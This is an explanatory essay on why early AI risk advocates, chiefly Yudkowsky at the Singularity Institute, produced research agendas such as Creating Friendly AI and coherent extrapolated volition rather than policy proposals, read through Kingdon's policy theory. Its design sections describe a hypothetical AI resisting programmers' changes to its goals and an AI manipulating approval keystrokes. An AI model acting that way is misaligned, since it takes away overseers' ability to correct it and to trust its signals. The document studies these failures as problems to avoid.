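# Research agendas instead of policy proposals in early AI risk advocacy

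## Kingdon's theory and the first AI risk organization

The Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit that opened in 2000, was the first organization devoted to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its staff worked mostly on the theory of how to design an AI whose goals are good for humans and stay that way. They argued against regulation and wrote very little that a government could have enacted.

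Political scientists have some reason to find this choice odd. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), one of the most cited books in policy studies, John Kingdon argued that advocates succeed when they have a worked-out course of action, which he called a solution, ready before attention turns to their problem. People who were involved at the time disagree about whether the institute's writings amounted to a solution in this sense, and about whether a shortage of concrete proposals kept outsiders away from the subject before 2013.

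### Streams and windows

Kingdon wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and leave others alone. From 1976 to 1979 he interviewed people in and around the US federal government who dealt with health and transportation. He conducted 247 interviews and 23 case studies, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. His findings did not fit the textbook sequence, in which officials notice a problem, ask for options and pick the best one. He proposed instead that three largely independent streams run through government side by side, with different people in each.

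The problem stream consists of conditions that officials notice because, for example, a disease rate climbs, a bridge collapses or an existing programme draws complaints. A condition becomes a problem only when people believe that somebody should do something about it. In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers, congressional staffers and budget analysts exchange ideas. Kingdon writes, in a passage excerpted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, that they try out their ideas by going to lunch, circulating papers and drafting bills. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, swings in the national mood and pressure from organized groups.

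Occasionally, officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and they have a motive to choose it, all at the same time. Kingdon called this brief opportunity a policy window. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) compares it to a space launch, which the people in charge will abort unless every relevant factor is right.

A policy entrepreneur still has to connect the problem to the solution. This is a person who uses their time, money and reputation to advance a proposal or an idea. Kingdon thought policy entrepreneurs had little control over events in Washington and described them as "surfers waiting for the big wave". Later research on smaller governments has found them more influential. In one of the cases Cairney collects, a Canadian municipal policy on emergency management with $100,000 in funding, the scale was small enough for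 one entrepreneur to influence all three streams.

Kingdon also distinguished influence over the agenda, meaning which subjects officials take seriously, from influence over the alternatives, meaning which responses they consider. Presidents, prominent members of Congress and the media are visible participants who affect the agenda. Academics, researchers and career officials work mostly out of public view and affect the alternatives. If that finding carries over to AI, a handful of researchers at a nonprofit had little hope of forcing their subject onto the agenda, and their best chance of influencing policy was to have responses ready for when someone else did.

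Bill Clinton's attempt to reform American health care in 1993, which Kingdon added in the book's second edition, is a good example of the model, partly because it failed. The problem and the politics were both in place, with a new president who had made health care a priority. There were plenty of plans, but the specialists had not agreed on one. As SuperSummary recounts Kingdon's reading, the issue won a prominent place on the governmental agenda (the subjects officials take seriously) and then had difficulty moving to the decision agenda (the much shorter list of subjects on their way to a decision). Congress never passed a bill. For a proposal to count as a solution in Kingdon's sense, a good part of the relevant specialists must have accepted it.

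### Why the solution has to come first

Kingdon argued for developing proposals before a problem gets attention, mainly because attention moves from one issue to the next within months, while a proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. By the time the window opens, he wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Advocates who want to use the window therefore have to do the work beforehand, when hardly anyone is interested. Most people who are new to politics expect the opposite order, in which advocates first show that there is a problem and then work out what to do.

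Cairney also takes from Kingdon the point that policymakers will not dwell on problems they think nobody can solve. This may matter more for AI risk than the danger of missing a policy window. If it is right, an advocate without a solution will lose policymakers' attention before a window opens, however good the evidence that the problem is real.

During the years of waiting, specialists do what Kingdon called softening up. They float an idea, hear the objections, amend it and float it again, in bills, speeches, hearings and papers. The proposal changes, and people get used to it. Kingdon compared this process to the primeval soup of early biology, in which molecules bumped into each other and combined. He thought that more of the change came from recombining familiar elements than from introducing new ones. That is discouraging for anyone whose idea really is new, since its elements are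 not yet familiar.

Kingdon took the idea of solutions that exist before their problems from *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972). The paper drew heavily on seven studies of universities, which it describes as "organized anarchies", where goals are vague, nobody fully understands how the work gets done, and people move in and out of decisions. It compares an occasion for making a decision to a garbage can into which participants throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Its example of a solution is a computer, which it calls "an answer actively looking for a question" because the computer is somebody's product, already on sale before a firm needs help with its payroll.

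Cohen and colleagues also turned the idea into a simulation. Ten choices and twenty problems arrive over the first ten of twenty time periods. Ten decision makers supply energy, and in each period each of them puts it all into a single choice, the one nearest to completion among those open to them. The organization makes a choice once the energy spent on it covers the demands of every problem attached to it. In the heaviest of the three workloads the sums balance exactly:

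- Energy available: 5.5 units a period for 20 periods is 110 units. Multiplying by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6, which stands for how well effort turns into results, leaves 66.
- Energy needed: 20 problems at 3.3 units each is also 66.

In principle, then, the organization can deal with everything, but only with perfect timing and no energy wasted on the wrong choice, and the paper calls the difficulty of this "obviously substantial". Kingdon's readers best remember the part of the verbal theory in which particular solutions meet particular problems, but the simulation replaces all of that with a single number, 0.6. The claim that solutions search for problems therefore comes from observing universities, and the simulation adds no evidence for it.

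Kingdon kept the streams independent but reduced their number from four to three. Cohen and colleagues' four streams were problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities. According to Signé's (2026) review for the Brookings Institution, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Kingdon combined participants and choice opportunities into the politics stream because he was more interested in the content of policy than in how organizations run.

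### Which proposals survive

Most of the ideas in the soup go nowhere. Kingdon thought that the survivors had certain things in common, which come down to four tests:

- **Technical feasibility.** Would it work if someone carried it out? Specialists drop ideas whose details nobody has worked through.
- **Fit with values.** Do the people who judge the idea find it acceptable in principle?
- **Tolerable cost.** Can the budget bear it?
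- **Likely acceptance.** Will the public put up with it, and will elected officials be receptive?

Restatements of the list agree on feasibility and cost but differ slightly on whose values count. SuperSummary refers to the values of the specialist community. A training sheet from Cochrane, the network that reviews medical evidence, refers to "dominant values and current national mood", and Signé, who reports a later attempt to make the tests measurable, refers to "prevailing norms". Specialists and the public may differ little in their values on a subject like health insurance, but they could differ widely on AI risk, because the specialists were AI researchers, and an idea that sounded sensible to the public might sound absurd to them (or the reverse).

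Kingdon's phrasing suggests that a solution must be thoroughly worked out, but governments sometimes commit themselves to something vague. Cairney cites British "prevention" policy, under which ministers agreed enthusiastically that public services should intervene earlier in people's lives but had only limited discussion of how. Signé describes a recent revision of the theory in which the first window produces a commitment, and the detailed proposal follows later through bargaining. Kingdon also defined entrepreneurs broadly, as advocates for proposals "or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). By that definition, a person who only wants the world to take AI risk seriously is already a policy entrepreneur. However, Petridou and colleagues list having the preferred solution available in advance among the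 requirements for success.

This elasticity has made the theory popular but also easy to misuse. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite Kingdon's book or the main handbook chapters on the theory. Only 334 of them, about a tenth, state in their abstracts that they apply it. DeLeo and colleagues also quote an earlier review's complaint that scholars in the area share a vocabulary but not definitions. Without shared definitions, an argument about whether a document "was a solution" may never be settled, so the terms need to be defined first.

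### Proposals, agendas and plans for donors

Advocates for a neglected problem can write at least three kinds of document, and early AI risk advocates wrote far more of one kind than of the others. Suppose, for example, that a group of engineers worries a city's old apartment blocks will collapse in an earthquake.

They might draft an ordinance that requires owners to reinforce any block above four storeys within ten years. This is a policy proposal, meaning a course of action that a government or other authority could adopt, such as a rule, ban, licence or budget line. An official who likes the ordinance can put it to a vote.

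Or they might publish a research agenda, which lists open problems in understanding how old masonry behaves and explains why each deserves study. Its readers are other researchers and the people who fund them. It contains no policy that a mayor could enact, even if the mayor agreed with all of it.

Or they might write to a foundation that $300,000 would pay two named engineers to test forty buildings over eighteen months, and that the work will count as a success if their method predicts which walls crack. This proposal is fundable because the donor learns what the money would buy, who would do the work and how to judge success.

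These can overlap. A research agenda with a budget and some names attached becomes fundable, and a bill that sets aside public money for the items on the list is a policy proposal with a research agenda inside it. The overlap is one reason for the argument over whether research counts as a solution at all. Still, the three have different readers, and a document that does well with one set of readers may be useless to another. Kingdon studied officials. Before 2013 the people whom the Singularity Institute most needed to win over were donors and scientists, and a theory of federal policymaking may not transfer to them intact. (It is some reassurance that the garbage can model came out of universities in the first place.)

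The outcome to explain is uptake, meaning that outsiders visibly adopt the concern. The signs of uptake are new funders, work on the problem by established AI researchers, and official statements. All three require people to commit money or working time or to risk their reputation, which is why press coverage and conference attendance are poor substitutes. This standard is much lower than Kingdon's, since he was interested in subjects on their way to a government decision. A foundation's first grant counts as uptake even if no legislator has heard of it.

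### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans take over the advance of technology. The institute originally aimed to reach that point sooner by building such a machine, and its founders expected the result to be good. Yudkowsky soon began to worry about what goals the machine would have. By 2001 the institute had published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long work on how to design those goals, and over the following years its purpose shifted from hastening the singularity to addressing the danger.

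For most of its first decade, the institute had only a handful of paid staff, and Yudkowsky did most of the research. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and the next year started the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In December 2012 it sold the conference and the Singularity name to Singularity University, a separate organization, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

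People involved in those years held four views of what the cause needed. Yudkowsky thought that it needed research and that regulation would not help. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, thought it needed law and drafted a rule. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell assessed the institute from a donor's point of view in 2011 and 2012 and objected that there was little to fund. The fourth view, associated with the technical agendas of 2014 to 2016, was that AI researchers had lacked a technical framework that would let them start work. The disagreement is about whether a research agenda counts as a solution, whether something else delayed uptake before 2013, and whether anyone would have taken up policy proposals if the institute had written them.

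## The case for research over regulation: Creating Friendly AI, 2001

Yudkowsky's objections to regulation grew out of a theory of how to design an AI, and some of them are hard to follow without it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets out the theory at nearly book length and ends with a chapter on policy. In September 2000, Yudkowsky took a break from a paper on how to build an AI to write a short companion piece on how to make one benevolent. The following April, in a mailing-list post titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), he announced a draft more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. The policy chapter made up 34 of its 740 kilobytes. In the chapter's headings, Yudkowsky marked his verdicts with a minus sign after "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign after "Selective support".

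The institute also published its Guidelines on Friendly AI, a set of recommendations for developing AI, with *Creating Friendly AI* as background. The guidelines included design features that a project might need early so that it could adopt a safer design later. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction by the institute, illustrates the value of such foresight with the Y2K bug: storing years with four digits is trivial if programmers think of it in advance but very expensive otherwise.

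### A goal the AI can doubt

Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if it made real-world plans and its actions benefited humans without harming them. He assumed that such an AI might rewrite itself until it was far more intelligent than any human. Keeping it ignorant or restraining it by force would stop working as it improved, so the design had to make it want the right things. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote.

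In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the AI's only top-level goal, or supergoal. Everything else is a subgoal, which the AI values only as far as it expects the subgoal to lead to Friendliness. One of his examples is a data-mining program that tries to be efficient because efficiency helps it fulfil users' requests, and fulfils requests because it is 98% confident that doing so is Friendly. The other 2% leaves room for exceptions, such as a request from Saddam Hussein. Mistaken subgoals are easy to fix, because the AI has no reason to keep a subgoal once it learns that the subgoal does not have the expected result.

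An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to resist changes to them. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one. It stops them, because its future self will then work towards all three things it now wants instead of only two. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of a factory AI whose supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists without any hostility, because a red car is worthless by its only standard.

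Suppose that "green" was a programmer's mistake from the start. Yudkowsky proposed three layers of design for recovering from mistakes, each dealing with a deeper kind of mistake than the last.

External reference semantics is for mistakes that the programmer notices. The AI treats its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, in the way that it might treat a belief about the colour of the sky. It does not store "green is right" as a fact. It stores the observation that a programmer typed "green", along with an estimate of how often programmers are right about such things. Yudkowsky worked through the arithmetic for an unnamed action that the AI thinks 90% likely to be Friendly. With green paint as the action, his numbers for 100,000 possible worlds are these:

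| What the programmer types next | Worlds where green is right | Worlds where green is wrong | AI's new confidence in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green is right" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "Green is wrong" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One sentence from a programmer is enough to overturn a belief the AI held with 90% confidence. The AI treats the programmers' silence as weak approval, because they are more likely to speak up when it makes a mistake.

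Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to accept correction. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI can raise those odds by learning more about what Friendliness is. It learns this mostly from the programmers, so cutting them off would work against its own goal.

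Yudkowsky warned that an AI's uncertainty about its goals is easy to fake. A designer could attach a number to each goal, let certain events raise or lower it, and call the number a probability. The AI's real goal might then be to cause those events, and it could try to bring about the keystrokes that signal approval of its actions. To avoid this, the AI has to distinguish between Friendliness and what anybody types about Friendliness.

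Shaper/anchor semantics is meant to handle mistakes that the programmer does not notice. A shaper is anything that helps produce a person's goals, such as a belief in moral equality, a liking for consistency or a false belief about the facts. The AI is supposed to learn the shapers as well as the instructions. For example, a programmer might tell the AI that cars should be green because he wants to give customers what they like and thinks they like green. If the AI finds out that customers like red, it can keep the programmer's aim, replace his false belief, and conclude without being told that the cars should be red.

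An anchor marks a conclusion whose reasons nobody fully knows. If the programmer thinks green is a good idea but cannot fully say why, the AI should look for his unstated reasons rather than drop green just because the one reason he gave turns out to be bad. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI built this way would depend less on who happened to program it, since people's reasons have more in common than their opinions do. He did not expect this to work early on, because he thought a young AI's guesses about human philosophy might well be useless or right only by coincidence.

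Causal validity semantics addresses mistakes in the design itself. The programmers might realize that an AI ought to care about people, and that they should never have built one to care about paint. An AI with only the other two layers may have no way to represent this thought. Everything it knows about its goals also came from the programmers, including the assurance that they are trustworthy. If it catches them in a serious lie, it could lose its reason to believe almost all of that at once.

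Yudkowsky's remedy was for the AI to treat its entire design as the result of what its makers were trying to do, and to undo anything that had distorted their intention. A person who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen deletes the "q" because they have no reason to think it an improvement. In the same way, the car-painting AI should conclude that its makers would have built an AI that cares about people if they had understood their task, and it should rewrite itself accordingly. This reasoning rests on the principle that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky admitted that the principle is flawed, because tracing the causes back far enough leads to a time before minds existed, when nothing was valid.

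In 2001 nobody could test most of this, because the upper layers need an AI that understands people well, and no such AI existed. *What is Friendly AI?* said only that Friendly AI "looks possible", and the institute knew of only one AI project advanced enough to take even the first steps. A Kingdon-style specialist who asked whether the idea would work in practice could not have gotten an answer.

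### The case against regulation

The design explains why Yudkowsky feared that lawmakers would make things worse. Nearly all public discussion of AI safety at the time was about controlling AIs, and people who wanted to make a feature mandatory always seemed to want one that was "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". The best-known model was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fixed rules for robots in his science fiction. But a fixed rule is a goal that the AI cannot doubt, and an AI with such a goal will resist correction. An AI that questions its own goals and rewrites its own code would seem full of loopholes to a legislator worried about rebellious machines. Yudkowsky expected Congress to close those loopholes by requiring goals that the AI could not doubt, which was the flaw he had designed the system to avoid.

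Yudkowsky did not rule out that Congress could come to understand the theory of Friendly AI, but he wanted to see that happen before making any plans that relied on it. He had the same doubts about a review board of eminent scientists. He conceded that the board could do some good without being better than the best researchers, as long as at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He weighed that benefit against the confusion the board would cause by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. He saw no reason to expect a committee of distinguished scientists to work out how to make an AI Friendly if it could not work out how to build one.

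Yudkowsky also doubted that regulation of Friendly AI could be enforced. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, had published guidelines recommending that any self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint, so that copying errors would scramble it. An inspector can check for that, and might be able to check, with more trouble, whether an AI project uses external reference semantics. But the design also requires programmers to be honest with themselves about their reasons for what they tell the AI, and Yudkowsky could not see how anyone would verify that. He compared the problem to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into cleanly separated parts. Programmers who understand modularity will write such code anyway, and the law can only force the others to write code that looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee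 a Friendly AI if followed and that a court could verify had been followed.

Yudkowsky also argued that official endorsement would freeze a theory he expected to improve and replace argument with political influence. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project's work, perhaps with the help of lists of design features, test problems and performance measures.

### The case against relinquishment

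In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that "we" should relinquish certain technologies, including advanced robotics and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky objected to the word "we", arguing that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. He proposed a test case in which the advocates of relinquishment would first persuade every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

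Without worldwide agreement, Yudkowsky thought a ban would stop only the people who obeyed it. The United States and most other countries might prohibit AI research, but computers would keep getting faster. Countries that ignored the ban would then be able to build an AI, followed by small groups and eventually "a lone hacker in a basement". Whoever built it first would be less likely to care about Friendliness than the researchers they replaced. He thought relinquishing AI made sense only if a delay of a few years was worth letting someone who ignored the ban build it first. He was more open to relinquishing technologies such as human cloning, where keeping a practice rare may achieve most of what its opponents want, but he thought rarity would not help with AI because a single advanced AI could change everything.

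This argument depends on the claim that faster computers make an AI easier to build, because brute force can replace insight, but not obviously easier to make Friendly, which Yudkowsky considered a problem of understanding. If a policy slowed AI research but not the chip industry, each year of delay would therefore widen the gap between the skill needed to build an AI and the skill needed to build a safe one.

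Yudkowsky also thought that frightened people compare risks badly. Instead of accepting a 20% risk of extinction, they may prefer a gamble with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk, even though the gamble's overall risk is 85.5%. He saw relinquishment as a gamble of this kind, made attractive by a small and probably imaginary chance of total safety.

### Selective support

Yudkowsky's alternative was selective support, which meant trying to speed up the technology one prefers. He wanted Friendly AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI could help humanity survive nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help make AI Friendly.

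Selective support for research has a practical advantage that matters greatly to a small organization. It does some good from the first donation or convert, and every further supporter adds to it, whereas a campaign for a law achieves little or nothing until it has enough power to pass the law. The institute was pursuing this strategy by running its own Friendly AI project while also urging other AI projects to adopt its ideas and distributing *Creating Friendly AI* itself.

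*Creating Friendly AI* contains a policy position. Its final recommendation is that anyone who wants to affect the outcome should support Friendly AI, "either through independent efforts, or through support of the Singularity Institute". This is aimed at donors and researchers, names no sum of money, and includes no request to any government. The lack of a request to governments is a little surprising, since they routinely give selective support through research budgets, and legislators could have approved public research money without understanding external reference semantics.

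### Weaknesses in the argument

Yudkowsky trusted the free choice of researchers because he explicitly assumed that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. The assumption is plausible if building an AI takes deep insight, because a person with that much insight might also see the danger. But by his own account it would not hold for long, because as computing power grew, building an AI would eventually require much less genius than making it Friendly. A well-funded project of ordinary ability could then build one first. He also listed the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary separately from the intelligence needed to build an AI, and people with one may lack the other.

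Yudkowsky's own later description of the field counts against the assumption too. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), he wrote that AI researchers still did not see Friendly AI as part of their problem. It was not even a blank spot on their map, he wrote, "because there is no notion that something is missing". He allowed for exceptions, such as a section on risks in the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Still, if his description was roughly right, the brightest researchers were not handling the problem. This also weakens the case against a review board. Yudkowsky thought a board could do good only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and a board that merely knew the problem existed would have met that condition.

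The prediction about Asimov Laws is harder to assess. Yudkowsky based it on proposals he had heard, which were surely crude, but he was predicting what would happen if legislators had only crude ideas to choose from. He also expected that public fear of AI might lead to bad laws whether or not he wanted any, and that misinformation had a good chance of peaking "at the worst possible time". Kingdon would have drawn the opposite lesson from this. If a policy window will open during a panic and officials will choose from the proposals already available, anyone who expects them to choose badly has a strong reason to have a better proposal ready. Yudkowsky also treated legislators' understanding as a prerequisite, but the purpose of softening up is to get them used to an unfamiliar theory.

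The argument about courts requires a law to be verifiable and to guarantee success, a standard that hardly any safety law meets. Building codes do not guarantee that buildings stay up, but they are worth having because fewer fall down. Yudkowsky could have replied that one failure with a powerful enough AI could be the last, so a lower failure rate is little comfort. But that reply is hard to reconcile with his advice on comparing risks. If a person should accept a 20% risk to escape an 85.5% one, they should also be interested in a law that reduces a risk from 40% to 30%, even if it guarantees nothing.

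He wrote, too, as though regulating AI meant prescribing its design. A government can also require developers to disclose what they are doing, inspect them, or hold them liable for damage, and none of this commits it to a theory of how an AI's goals should work. (Bill Hibbard, who did want a law, later replied to Yudkowsky and drafted one.)

The case against relinquishment is the strongest of the set. A ban that only the conscientious obey could let people who care less about safety take the lead, and in 2001 there was no sign of the political unity that a worldwide ban would need. The case is less convincing against anything short of a total ban. Countries have not given up nuclear weapons, but they have kept the number of nuclear-armed states small, and Yudkowsky's test case did not allow for such partial success. He also assumed that nobody could slow the growth of computing power. He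 dismissed the idea of slowing it in a couple of sentences, by challenging its supporters to abolish nuclear weapons first or to turn the United Nations into a planetwide liberal democracy.

Selective support is difficult here because Friendly AI and unFriendly AI have nearly everything in common. It works best when the desired and feared technologies share little, as with vaccines and biological weapons (though even those overlap). Yudkowsky predicted that a project would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly. If he was right, a donation to such a project would mostly fund the rest of the AI, and the results might help competitors who skipped the work on Friendliness. Supporting only the theory would avoid this problem, but the theory protects people only if whoever builds the first powerful AI decides to use it.

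### Later versions of the position

Yudkowsky did not stand by the 2001 text for long. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) updated the theory's account of what Friendliness is. In June 2006, he circulated a draft of the chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, and asked people to redirect any links to *Creating Friendly AI* there (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). On his personal website, he described most of his old writing as badly obsolete and advised readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Neither statement singles out the policy chapter, whose main conclusions survived.

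Yudkowsky's reasoning had changed in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, where he sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people defect, and he considered such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large group, such as a legislature or the countries of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. Halting a technology tends to require unanimity, slowing one down requires a majority, and speeding one up requires only local effort. He therefore preferred selective support, arguing that raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change.

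The tone towards politics is milder. Yudkowsky wrote that majoritarian strategies sometimes work if their supporters have decades to build a movement and are prepared to give their lives to it. He also wrote that ordinary legislation on AI would be useful if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unFriendly ones. The law would then not have to prevent every mistake. It could require researchers to report publicly how they meant to make their AIs Friendly, or penalize those whose AIs did damage, two kinds of rule that the 2001 chapter had left out.

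He still opposed relying on legislation, but now mainly because he doubted that those conditions would hold. He thought an AI that began to improve itself would probably advance in a sharp jump, perhaps within weeks. The first AI to do so could then wipe out humanity or prevent any other AI from doing so, depending on whether its builders had got it right. A law that made most AIs safe would not help if the first one was unsafe. His case against regulation now depended on how fast AI would improve, so someone who expected slower progress could accept the rest of his reasoning and still favour a law.

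Yudkowsky allowed that he might be wrong about how fast AI would advance. If no sharp jump came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making the majority of AIs Friendly, and the technical work done for the harder case would still be useful. He was probably right about the technical work, but the political work would be much harder to postpone. By his own estimate a majoritarian strategy takes decades, and the officials Kingdon described need years to get used to an idea, so people who waited to see whether AI would advance slowly before working on legislation would start very late.

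The institute had moved a little further by 2010, when *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) dealt with Joy's proposal in two short paragraphs. The paper said that the benefits of AI, and the competitive advantages it would bring, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". This is a good deal weaker than calling relinquishment impossible and its advocates a danger. Friendly AI remained the institute's "primary approach", but the paper also listed three other fields of research the institute hoped to start: emulating human brains, including legal frameworks to govern it; modelling AI risks with tools such as game theory; and improving institutions, including international cooperation on AI and ways to avoid an arms race that the competitor least concerned with safety might win.

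Yudkowsky and colleagues now considered international agreements a subject worth studying rather than a mistake. They cited a 2009 paper on arms control and intelligence explosions by Carl Shulman, one of the group, but proposed no treaty terms, agency or budget. They said the institute was too small to do all the research it wanted, and invited readers to join it as co-authors or visiting fellows.

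## Coherent extrapolated volition as a proposal, 2004

The 2001 design was for an AI that would accept correction while it learned what Friendliness was, but it specified little about what the AI should conclude. In a May 2004 essay, first called "Collective Volition", Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He described the essay as not technical in an announcement published as the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004). The proposal soon became known as coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

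In the essay, Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping an AI's goal stable while it rewrote itself, choosing something good for it to do, and specifying goals in a way that would not kill everyone by accident. CEV addresses the second problem. He considered the third the hardest, because an AI trained to make people smile might end up with a goal it could satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

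### What people would want

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose under better conditions.

CEV does this for every living human, and the programmers get no more say than anyone else. The AI has to model people under four idealized conditions:

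- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster, which Yudkowsky stretched to include thinking better.
- They are closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really he just hates him. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, his volition does not include killing Steve.
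- They have grown up further together, since people change by living with and arguing with each other.

People also have views about which of their desires should count, and the AI has to take these into account as well.

An AI whose goal was to satisfy human wishes could achieve it by altering humans to be easily satisfied. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to close this loophole by asking what extrapolated humankind would decide instead of what it would want. The AI would treat its own decisions as an approximation of extrapolated humankind's, so it would not alter humans if they would not decide to be altered.

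### When wishes conflict

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far the AI should trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best possible prediction is that Fred, a hypothetical person, has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium one he would first need a lot of education and argument, and at a long one he would find the wish incomprehensible.

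Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so it is not a majority vote. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

Suppose there are ten villagers and three possible actions. Both the example and its scoring are invented, since the essay has no formula. Each villager's extrapolated wish has a strength from 0 to 10, which the AI multiplies by a reliability between 0 and 1. Reliability falls with spread, muddle and distance. The AI adds the resulting scores for an action and subtracts those against it. It needs 50 points to do something but only 20 to prevent something.

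| Possible action | Extrapolated wishes | Total | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease | 9 in favour (strength 8, reliability 1); 1 indifferent | 72 | 50 | The AI acts |
| Replace the village's two languages with one | 6 in favour (strength 3, reliability 0.5); 1 against (strength 10, reliability 1); 3 indifferent | −1 | 50 | The AI holds back |
| Stop the villagers from draining a marsh | 10 in favour (strength 8, reliability 0.4) | 32 | 20 | The AI stops them |

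The plan for a single language has six supporters and one opponent, but it fails because its supporters are lukewarm and muddled. Yudkowsky gave a similar example, in which a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

The marsh is the more troubling case. If all ten villagers want to drain it today, but the AI predicts that they would bitterly regret it years later for reasons they could not yet follow, the AI overrules them all. The same 32 points would not be enough for it to dig a second marsh, and Yudkowsky wanted distance and spread to weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't".

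If humanity's wishes as a whole were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

Yudkowsky doubted the rules on coherence before he had finished the essay. He meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what system humankind wanted next, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI. Two days after writing the rules, he decided that they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, and that they belonged mainly to a possible later arrangement he called a "Nice Place to Live". He left them in to show that he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

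### Safeguards

The procedure's main safeguard is that if people's extrapolated volitions reject being extrapolated, the AI replaces itself with something they prefer or shuts down. Yudkowsky contrasted this with proposals to give an AI a few great moral principles. As far as he knew, none of those proposals had a way out if the principles were wrong.

Yudkowsky also considered a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was not sure this was wise, because someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it over interracial marriage, and he thought even a good future was bound to have some feature that would horrify people today. But he did not rule the judge out.

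The programmers could switch the AI off before a point of no return, but they could not steer it towards results they liked. If CEV failed, they could try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants. Yudkowsky suggested a limit of about three tries, since a team that went through sixteen would in effect be choosing the outcome.

### Legislators, donors and programmers

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes no duty for AI developers, no agency and no public spending, so a legislator who agreed with it would have had nothing to introduce as a bill. A law requiring AIs to follow CEV would have been meaningless because nobody at the time could build one that did. Yudkowsky also regarded political argument about AI as a distraction.

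Donors could support Yudkowsky through the Singularity Institute, whose May 2004 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, had items on a challenge grant and on recent donors. The essay also set fees for speculating on his mailing list about what CEV would decide. People had to give the institute $10 for 48 hours of argument, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the singularity, though they could point out problems for free. But the essay did not specify which research donations would pay for, how long it would take or how donors could tell whether it had worked.

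Yudkowsky wrote that his proposal "says what I currently want" but "doesn't say how to do it." He called the extrapolation step "something complicated" and thought that writing it as an ordinary program would be far beyond hopeless. He thought a generally intelligent AI would have to learn to do it, using models of people's minds as detailed as the task required. He expected to replace the concepts of spread, muddle and distance with something more elegant once he had more theory.

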